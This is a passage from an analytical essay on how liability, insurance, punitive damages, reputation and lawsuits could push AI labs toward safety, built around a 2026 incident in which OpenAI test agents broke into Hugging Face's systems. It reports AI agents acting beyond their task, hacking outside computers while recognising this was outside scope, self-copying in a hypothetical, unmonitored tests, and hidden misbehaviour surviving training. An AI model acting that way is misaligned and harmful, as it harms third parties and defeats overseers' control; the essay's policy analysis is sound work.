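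But a lab's owners have more to lose as its value grows, so success should strengthen their fear of ruin by liability. The largest technology companies also have profitable businesses outside AI, so losing the race would hurt them but not ruin them. Evans and Gilpatric's model doesn't clearly predict how much care a company will take when it is staking everything on a launch, because it assumes that profits cluster around one most likely level. They recognise that if a company will probably either triumph or collapse, its care may rise and fall unpredictably as its assets grow.

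### What competition adds to the price of care

Competition can make a precaution cost a lab more than it costs society, even if the lab is in no danger of failing. In the invented example, suppose the $100 million monitoring system also delays a product, and a rival wins customers who would have brought the lab $80 million in profit. The precaution then costs the lab $180 million, but it still costs society about $100 million, because the rival gains roughly what the lab loses. Even with the $2 billion penalty, this lab would gain nothing by taking the precaution. If all labs had to install the same system, none would lose customers to the others, and the cost to each would fall back to $100 million.

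This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Friedman sees it in a remark by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Musk may have been excusing something he wanted to do anyway, but his reasoning makes sense for anyone who expects the others to go ahead. A fine for accidents does little to change that expectation.

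Competition reduces only some kinds of care. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, so the lab that solves this problem will win business from the others. The victims of an escaped agent may never have bought anything from the lab, and preventing the escape doesn't make the product more attractive. In a December 2025 paper, Trout's example of a catastrophic accident of this kind is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar, though with much less harm to the victims.

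Each lab would also rather let another lab pay for safety research, because much of the cost comes at the start and rivals can copy published results. Trout's evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks consists of press reports that they rushed dangerous-capability tests or ran them after release, the closure of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. The survey shows only that researchers think there is too little safety research, and a lab can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. The press reports are better evidence, because those tests are meant to give warning before a dangerous model is in use.

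Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. He suspects that neither Musk nor Sam Altman of OpenAI would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it is hard to disagree with. If people believe that the first company to build a far more capable AI will decide humanity's future, no damages award can outweigh their reasons to hurry.

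### Compulsory insurance

A lab that can't pay for a disaster could still pay an insurance premium based on the risk. Suppose a test programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $20 million a year. If better monitoring halved the risk and the insurer could see this, the premium would fall to $10 million. That saving would give the lab a reason to install the monitoring this year.

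Labs will not buy enough of this insurance by choice. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 that the person with $30,000 would never have had to pay anyway. Trout therefore wants the law to require the insurance. His mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and would encourage the labs to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns outright, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which he says did not fund the research.

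Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a 2001 Texas law as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. According to the American Economic Association, the law made oil and gas drillers insure against damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record. But those insurers could learn from thousands of wells and decades of accidents, while an insurer of AI labs would have a handful of customers whose products change every few months, and almost no past catastrophes to study.

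Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else now pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and Shavell found that it depends on what the insurer can see. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. Similarly, an auditor could have found out before July that no monitor was running on OpenAI's hacking tests, but would have had much more trouble foreseeing that staff who received an alert would advise letting the test continue.

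The premium may be too small to matter. A saving of $10 million a year is unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on research. Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would do nothing about the race, because each lab would still face the same trade-off between safety and speed. He places his hopes in other measures insurers can take, such as refusing cover, enforcing safety codes and paying for safety research. An insurer of several competing labs has no stake in which of them wins. If a lab needs a policy before it may run dangerous tests, the insurer's refusal would stop the tests, a much stronger threat than a higher premium. The requirement would have to apply to testing as well as sales, since most of the agents in the July breach ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

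Insurers would have a financial reason to use this power well, because they stand to lose their own capital if they approve a dangerous lab. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this case for insurance and compares it with proposals for licensed private organisations that would certify labs as safe and compete for their business. Those certifiers would have less reason to be rigorous. But insurers compete for business too. Trout discusses critics who have found that some insurers underpriced risks to gain market share, and that others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. A single mutual would have less reason to underprice, although its owners would be the labs it was supposed to restrain.

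Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps when the underlying problem is financial distress. They would rather require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that this rule could add to the distress, because a company that may not operate with assets below the minimum is closer to closure than it was before. He also argues that they overlook everything insurers do besides charging premiums. His first point seems right for a start-up that would have to borrow to meet the requirement, but weaker for one that can raise billions from investors.

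The most serious limit on insurance is the amount of cover available. Trout puts the ceiling for commercial cover at $20 billion for one company, and Weil puts the usual maximum at about $10 billion. Cover of $20 billion could pay for a breach many times worse than the one at Hugging Face, but it is only 0.4 per cent of Ball's $5 trillion. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude damage from critical infrastructure failures, one of the likelier results of a serious cyberattack.

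Friedman's proposal would raise the limit on how much can be paid by making the other labs cover whatever the responsible lab can't, in shares that depend on how risky each of them is. This would give every lab a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. To address moral hazard, he suggests that the others pay only after the responsible lab has run out of money, so that it gains nothing by counting on their help. Even so, five companies at Ball's valuation of Anthropic would be worth $4 trillion together, and they could not turn all of that into cash.

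### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging labs in advance for harms that nobody could pay for afterward. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover what the victim lost, and can sometimes add punitive damages. Weil would have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, an incident that did little harm but could have done much more, and base the amount on the disaster the lab had risked.

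In his AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a system that did some ordinary harm but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use. Weil also gives the system a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. This adds 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A lab that expected to pay such sums would have reason to take the larger danger into account, even though nobody could sue it after an extinction.

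Weil would tie punitive damages to how much insurance a lab has, starting from the assumption that insurance covers harms up to roughly today's limits. If a lab could show that it was insured for $100 billion, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and courts would count only the risk of larger harms toward punitive damages.

One objection is that no jury can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance. Weil expects the two sides to call rival experts and the jury to arrive at a rough number. He argues that this is good enough because a lab deciding whether to run a risky test cares about what it will pay on average, so errors do no harm unless they are consistently too high or too low. But they may well be. A jury that has just heard how agents broke into a company could easily overestimate what might have followed, and a jury that finds talk of extinction absurd would put the risk at zero.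 Weil himself warns against reading too much into the particular way a system failed.

Current American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. Near misses do little damage by definition, so the constitutional limit would restrict punitive damages most in exactly the cases Weil cares about.

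The proposal also depends on near misses being common. Suppose a risky project carries $1 billion of uninsurable expected harm. If it is certain to produce one near miss that ends in court, punitive damages of $1 billion will equal the expected harm. If the chance of such a near miss is only 1 in 100, the damages have to be $100 billion. Few labs could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. The scheme would not deter a disaster that came without any smaller incident first.

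Labs might also remove the warning signs and leave the danger in place. After the July breach, a lab could block its test machines from reaching Hugging Face's website, which would prevent little beyond a repeat of that breach. It could also train away visible misbehaviour while the hidden kind that worries METR remained. Either measure would reduce the number of near misses, and therefore the lab's costs.

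Weil's partial answer is that courts should ask what a lab would have done if it had badly wanted to avoid the small harm, and how far those measures would also have reduced the risk of the large one. The larger the overlap, the higher the punitive damages should be. Monitoring every test is the natural way to prevent a break-in like July's, and it should also catch agents attempting something worse. Punitive damages in that case would therefore be high. They would be low for an incident whose least expensive remedy was a narrow patch. This gives labs an incentive to take the right precautions, provided that the court can work out which those are. A lab will usually know better than the court whether it has fixed the underlying fault or only its visible effects.

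His answer does not help when a lab conceals an incident. In the invented example, once a break-in has happened, lowering the chance of exposure by ten percentage points saves the lab an expected $30 million if exposure costs $300 million, and $200 million if it costs $2 billion. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argues that markets already punish a company that discloses a weakness or the misuse of its product while competitors that stay silent go unpunished, and large punitive damages would add to the penalty for disclosure. Courts could award lower damages for incidents that a lab reports itself, which would give labs less reason to hide incidents but would also reduce what an incident costs them.

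## What incidents have done to reputation, revenue and investment

A lab can lose money over an incident even if no one takes it to court. Customers may cancel, investors may pay less for its shares, employees may resign, and suppliers may demand safeguards before they keep working with it. In the formula for the lab's choice, these losses are the part of L that doesn't depend on legal action. They are hard to measure at OpenAI because it is a private company, and the public learns about its finances mostly through leaks. The leaked figure that made OpenAI look least harmed by the breach was about $20 billion too high.

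### Customers

In mid-August, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its recent rate) above $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put the figure near $70 billion and said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. If both figures were right, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have grown by about 70 per cent in six weeks, shortly after the company admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

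The $70 billion figure was a mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) traces it to investors, who took an August figure of $40 billion and added the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI had reported to them. But they were using Anthropic's method of calculating annualised revenue, which differs from OpenAI's. The correct figure for September was about $50 billion. If the 70 per cent was right, OpenAI's own starting point was about $29 billion, so comparing September's $50 billion with August's $40 billion does not give a valid growth rate.

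The corrected figure is better supported than most. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had ended September with close to $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing one unnamed person, put actual revenue for July to September at $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Tripling in a year means growing by an average of a little over 30 per cent a quarter, so OpenAI grew unusually fast in the quarter of the breach.

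Consumers did not leave in visible numbers either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November, slightly more than in the second quarter. They made up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies a total of about 1.2 billion. The number of paying customers doesn't show how many cancelled and were replaced by new ones.

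Business customers are a better test because they have more reason to worry. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe loses nothing when a research model attacks Hugging Face, but a company that gives an agent access to its computers has to consider what else the agent might do there. Yet *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. The claim does not show how many customers hesitated, but it is hard to reconcile with business customers leaving in large numbers.

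Growth then stopped, with annualised revenue still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal forecast, according to the unnamed people in Hindustan Times. They attributed this largely to the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini adds stronger competition, including a well-received model that Google released in late November. Neither Forlini nor the unnamed people blamed the breach.

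### Why growth does not mean the breach was free

Revenue that rises after an incident may still be lower than it would have been without the incident. OpenAI's sales were already climbing steeply before July, and Bloomberg mentions other reasons for growth in the third quarter, including competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work. Sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September. Customers who stay because prices have fallen may also trust the company less than before.

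If OpenAI would have grown by 55 per cent in that quarter without the breach, rather than 50, then the breach cost it about $340 million in three months. That is more than the $300 million that exposure cost the lab in the invented example about monitoring, but nobody could detect it in figures rounded to the nearest billion.

The loss might also arrive late. A business with a yearly contract may not act on its doubts until the contract comes up for renewal, and the third quarter ended only ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The flat autumn could be a delayed effect of the breach, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have done in October and November without it. The claim that the breach cost nothing has the same weakness. Even a clear loss of trust would have several possible causes, because at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT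 does to children and adults, as the Associated Press reports.

Unsafe behaviour may have cost OpenAI revenue without any customer leaving in protest. According to Business Today, the company withdrew its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards. If Astra would have sold better than GPT-6.2 did, OpenAI lost sales by withdrawing it. Whether it would have is a guess, since Astra was never released.

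Anthropic sells similar products to similar customers, so its revenue can be used to check whether OpenAI fell behind after July, but Anthropic has had incidents too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one. Bloomberg puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, up 47 per cent on the previous quarter, after growth of more than 140 per cent in the quarter before that. Its growth slowed while OpenAI's sped up, the opposite of what one would expect if customers were leaving OpenAI for a safer rival. Anthropic still added more revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion to OpenAI's $3.3 billion.

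### Investors and the two share offerings

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that in late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November it had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that might reach $20 billion, according to unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV. In December the company was reportedly still struggling to complete the round.

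OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November, the eight months that included the breach. It was still $150 billion, or 11 per cent, below what the company had hoped for. NDTV attributes the shortfall to a general fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres and the possibility of new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. The same mood hurt Anthropic at least as much, so these figures don't show that investors singled OpenAI out. Investors who had discussed valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion were now talking of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, a drop of 13 to 20 per cent.

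The clearest commercial consequence is the delay of OpenAI's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, which the company itself linked to safety. OpenAI had filed confidentially for the offering in June. On 12 September Sam Altman said that it would have to wait (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). On 29 September he said that the company first had to be able to make "confident safety claims" about its models. He may also have wanted to postpone disclosing OpenAI's finances, since its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

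Altman's explanation counts against the idea that investors will discipline labs. He told reporters that going public during such a change could pressure the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. A listing would make a lab more careful if shareholders punished danger more severely than delay, but Altman evidently expected them to care more about delay. He did not rule out a later listing, and said that waiting too long would be "bad for the world".

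Anthropic went ahead and listed on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The price was above the $70 to $78 range in its updated prospectus (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Orders came to about six times the shares on offer, and the shares closed the first day 17 per cent above the offer price (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They later dipped below $83, but were 45 per cent above it in early December.

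Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than 90 pages of its prospectus on risks and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally. Buyers could also read that Anthropic's revenue had reached $33.2 billion in nine months, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. With revenue growing thirteenfold, buyers could have taken the incidents seriously, valued the shares lower because of them and still paid a record sum. The sale shows that incidents on this scale do not stop a lab from raising money, but it does not show how much they lowered the price buyers were willing to pay.

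Altman's worry about shareholders now applies to Anthropic. On the day of its listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money strengthened the company's resolve. That may be true, since a rich lab can afford to wait. But Anthropic has not yet had to choose between a precaution and a quarter's results as a listed company, so the promise is untested.

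Losing customers or funding could also make a lab less careful. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies take less care when they fear low profits. OpenAI is not close to failing. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, nearly three years' worth at the $45 billion it reportedly expects to burn in 2026. But it has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, so it needs its revenue to grow. A boycott that left OpenAI short of money could give it a reason to hurry the next model.

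### Staff and suppliers

Skilled staff are scarce, and a researcher who resigns over safety may take knowledge to a competitor, so a lab has some reason to keep worried researchers content. Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible loss of key employees among its risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But an employee who holds shares in the lab gains if it avoids an incident and also if the public never hears of one, at least until he has sold. Anthropic's existing shareholders will be allowed to sell their locked-up shares in stages around the company's first earnings reports.

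Suppliers also have leverage. A company that rents out computing power could refuse to run a lab's dangerous tests until the lab improved its sandboxes, but it would risk losing a great deal of income. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI, by 2029. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. These suppliers would suffer if a catastrophe closed a lab, so they have a reason to ask questions. Day to day, though, they benefit when the lab runs more computers for longer, and a supplier that also develops models has to worry about its own incidents.

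### Share prices after data breaches

Economists have studied a similar problem at companies whose shares trade every day. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern when bad news arrives:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate a and b from the company's past prices. If its shares normally match the market but fall 1 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them across many companies, so that unrelated price movements tend to cancel out.

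Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, studied 66 security breaches between 1996 and 2001. The companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value, or about $1.65 billion each, within two days of the announcement. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, studied 79 breaches that exposed personal data and found a smaller loss of about 0.6 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant within days.

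The effect of a breach on share prices seems to depend a good deal on the type of breach. In *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) studied 43 breaches from 1995 to 2000 and found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall. Shares fell by more than 5 per cent when intruders had reached confidential data, but did not fall significantly after other breaches. The 5 per cent figure is rough because only about a quarter of the cases involved confidential data.

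Even small percentage losses would be large sums for a lab. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 0.6 per cent loss is $7.5 billion, and a 2.1 per cent loss is about $26 billion. If exposure cost the lab in the monitoring example $7.5 billion, the $100 million system would be worth about $590 million to it, so it would buy the system. But the lab has this incentive only if the loss lasts. An owner who holds on through a two-day dip loses nothing, and Acquisti and colleagues could not show that the dip lasted longer.

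The companies in these studies were mostly victims, as Hugging Face was in July, whereas OpenAI's models were the intruder. Investors might judge OpenAI more harshly than a victim, because the intrusion casts doubt on the product it sells, or more leniently, because its customers lost no data. Campbell and colleagues' results support the more lenient prediction, as does Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt a company's customers and those that hurt strangers.

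OpenAI also has no daily share price. Its value can be observed when it sells shares to investors, and those sales show a rise of 47 per cent between March and November, against which a loss of 2 per cent would be undetectable. Alphabet and Meta have daily share prices, but these reflect advertising as well as AI. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to measure how investors react to an incident at a company that does little besides AI.

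We can isolate an incident's effect on share prices only if no other major news affects them at the same time. On 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was flat, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell by 12 per cent and Nvidia's fell by 8 per cent. But Nvidia's chief executive had faced a Senate hearing the day before, and we cannot tell from one day's prices how much each event contributed.

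### When every lab has had an incident

A customer who wants to punish a lab has to take their business elsewhere. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major lab has identified the same problem. That reflects badly on AI, but it also gives customers much less reason to leave OpenAI. Raj notes reports of similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The incidents were not equally serious, and buyers with enough information could compare how quickly each lab noticed and what it had ignored beforehand, but few have it.

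Suppose, with invented figures, that an incident drives away customers who would have brought in $1 billion in profit. If they blame only the lab responsible, that lab loses the whole $1 billion, and its rivals may gain some of it. If they lose faith in AI generally, and five labs of equal size share the loss, the lab responsible loses $200 million and the other $800 million is external harm, borne by its rivals.

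Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic to measure the damage from the July breach would miss this industry-wide harm, because both companies would have suffered it.

Trout compares the danger to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which became less profitable and grew more slowly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and the accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. Trout thinks an AI accident on that scale could bring an "AI winter" in which the industry shrinks or collapses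 and the public goes without the technology's benefits for a generation.

The July breach was not an accident on that scale, and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about half in the same quarter. The comparison with nuclear power may also exaggerate how easily the public could turn on AI, since people can subscribe to a chatbot without the licence and local consent that a reactor needs. But data centres also need permits and local consent, and investors were already worrying in November that building them would become harder. If public anger ever hurts the labs badly, it may do so more through construction and regulation than through cancelled subscriptions, and it would then affect careful and careless labs alike.

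Shared danger can give companies a reason to police one another. American nuclear operators realised after 1979 that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, spread good practice and grade operators. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses its inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers it unusually effective, but stresses that it had the backing of a government agency that could revoke licences.

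The same fear can lead companies to keep one another's secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI labs from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A lab that fears for its reputation has a similar reason not to investigate, and if the whole industry shares that reputation, its competitors also have a reason to prefer that it not investigate.

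AI labs have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout considers it far from a nuclear-style inspectorate. Good intentions would not make up for the lack of an inspectorate. Suppose each of five well-meaning labs has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one lab makes the mistake. The most optimistic lab then decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Neither liability nor concern for reputation will stop that lab, because it believes its model is safe.

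Friedman proposes making the labs pay for one another's disasters, so that an accident at one would leave the others with a bill as well as a damaged reputation. Nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, when Congress required all of them to contribute after any plant accident whose damages exceeded the owner's insurance. Trout points out that they did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

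## Who can sue, and on what grounds

Customers and investors did little to punish OpenAI for the July breach, so any serious penalty would have to come from legal action. By the end of November, a nonprofit and the state of California had sued OpenAI over its agents' break-ins, and Florida had cited them in an older lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating. Hugging Face itself had not sued.

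Laws against hacking mostly apply to people who intend to break into a computer, and nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Other laws don't require that intent, but a plaintiff suing under them needs either the kind of loss that courts compensate or a legal right to sue on the public's behalf.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face has the simplest claim, since the agents broke into its computers and its staff had to remove them. But the company indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

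Hugging Face had several likely reasons not to sue OpenAI. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face, and the two companies shared information while they investigated the breach. In September Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face. A lawsuit would also have let OpenAI's lawyers ask how Hugging Face's login credentials came to be on the public internet. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had sounded conciliatory from the start. In a July statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, he said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". A claim that Delangue demanded $100 million from OpenAI is unconfirmed, and the news reports on the lawsuits don't mention it.

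Hugging Face's choice may have made sense for the company while weakening deterrence. Suppose, with invented figures, that it could have recovered $5 million in court but would have lost $10 million of business with OpenAI and Nvidia. It would have dropped the claim even if a judgment would have made every lab more careful, because other companies would have enjoyed most of that benefit. The exposure probability in the formula for the lab's choice therefore depends both on whether someone traces a break-in to the lab and on whether those who can sue want to.

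### Negligence

Negligence is the natural ground for suing over an accident because it doesn't require intent to harm. The plaintiff must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates.

Foreseeability is one thing courts consider when deciding whether the lab owed the duty and how far its liability extends. It is usually enough that harm of the same general kind was foreseeable, so Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face through those particular flaws. After the warnings of May, June and early July, an attack on somebody else's computer was foreseeable, even if nobody at OpenAI foresaw it.

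Courts often judge reasonable care by a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. The owner is negligent if a precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. Economists compare the cost with the expected harm that the precaution would have prevented. In the invented example, the monitoring system cost $100 million and prevented $150 million of expected harm to outsiders (15 per cent of $1 billion), so a lab that skipped it would be negligent. The precaution OpenAI skipped would probably have cost much less, because OpenAI already had monitors and didn't run them on these tests.

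OpenAI could answer that other labs have had the same trouble, as its spokesman did when California sued. What others in an industry do is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though few tugboat owners supplied them.

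Damage is harder to prove. Hugging Face lost staff time, replaced credentials and had to secure its servers again, but California courts generally refuse negligence claims for financial losses without injury to people or property. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its machines. An organisation whose files the agents only read would have a weaker case. Negligence claims are therefore weakest after a near miss, when the lab may have been very careless but caused little damage that a court would compensate.

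### Hacking laws without a hacker

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing the breach counts toward that sum. Hugging Face could probably show the loss, but it would have trouble proving that the access was intentional.

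A company's intentions are normally those of the people who work for it. No one at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack outside systems. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but a computer program is not a legal person, and no settled rule makes its reasoning count as its developer's intent.

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, so the term "AI agent" can mislead. An employer must often pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, a lab might be liable for whatever its agents did during a test. Courts would have to stretch the federal Act considerably to apply the rule this way. The Act also expressly bars victims from suing under it over negligent software design, which is roughly what Hugging Face would allege.

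California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is a little broader. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. The "causes" wording better describes a lab that sets hundreds of agents to work. But the lab must still have acted knowingly, and only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under the Act directly.

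A plaintiff can prove knowledge by showing willful blindness, which the US Supreme Court has defined, in a patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI, alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

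OpenAI's published account doesn't fit that definition well. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue and the leaders' ignorance of the message board look more like poor judgement and poor communication. LASST's best evidence is the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI knew that its containment had failed. But to meet the definition, someone at the company must also have thought it highly probable that agents would break into other people's computers. Internal messages might show that someone did, but LASST can ask for them only if the case survives OpenAI's early attempts to end it.

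### What California's rule on autonomous AI changes

A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If an agent escaped from a test and deleted a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the lab for negligence. In California, AB 316 would prevent the lab from arguing that the agent's decision, which no employee made or expected, broke the link between the lab's conduct and the damage. The lab could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the hospital shared the blame. The hospital would still have to prove that the lab took too little care.

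AB 316 also doesn't relieve a plaintiff of proving the knowledge that the computer-access law requires. It stops OpenAI from using the defense that the AI acted by itself, but OpenAI can still argue that its staff did not know. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST's complaint relies on AB 316, but the rule will probably help victims who sue in negligence more than it helps LASST.

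### LASST and the right to sue

LASST filed its case in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that once Hugging Face had held back and Nvidia had announced its purchase, it was important that "somebody do it". The group says no AI agent has hacked it, as far as it knows, so it can't sue as a victim under the computer-access law.

LASST sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, and LASST relies on the computer-access law for this claim. To win on that ground, it must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Unfairness is easier to prove, because courts can weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness without asking what anyone intended. LASST argues that "externalizing the harms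 of its unsafe decision-making" is unfair, which is close to the economists' complaint that a lab ignores external harm.

To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's voters added the requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing on behalf of people who had not been harmed. LASST says the hack forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators, civil society and the public.

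The argument has support in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that an organisation can sue on this basis if it spent the resources pursuing a mission it already had rather than preparing the lawsuit.

OpenAI will probably argue that LASST meets neither condition. If a group exists to warn regulators about dangerous technology, warning them about the Hugging Face breach looks like its normal work, not a diversion from it. And if LASST reused legal analyses from August in its September complaint, OpenAI will call them preparation for the lawsuit. A judge could therefore dismiss the case over when and why staff worked a few hours, before considering whether a lab is responsible for its agents.

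LASST wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers or causing access to them, and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. It seeks no damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The case could matter more for its ruling on who can sue than for any remedy against OpenAI. Whitmer told POLITICO that his reading of the law would also cover incidents at other AI companies. If the court accepts LASST's standing, a lab could be sued even when the victim has reasons not to sue, such as friendly relations with the lab, embarrassment or a pending acquisition by one of the lab's suppliers.

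### California's lawsuit

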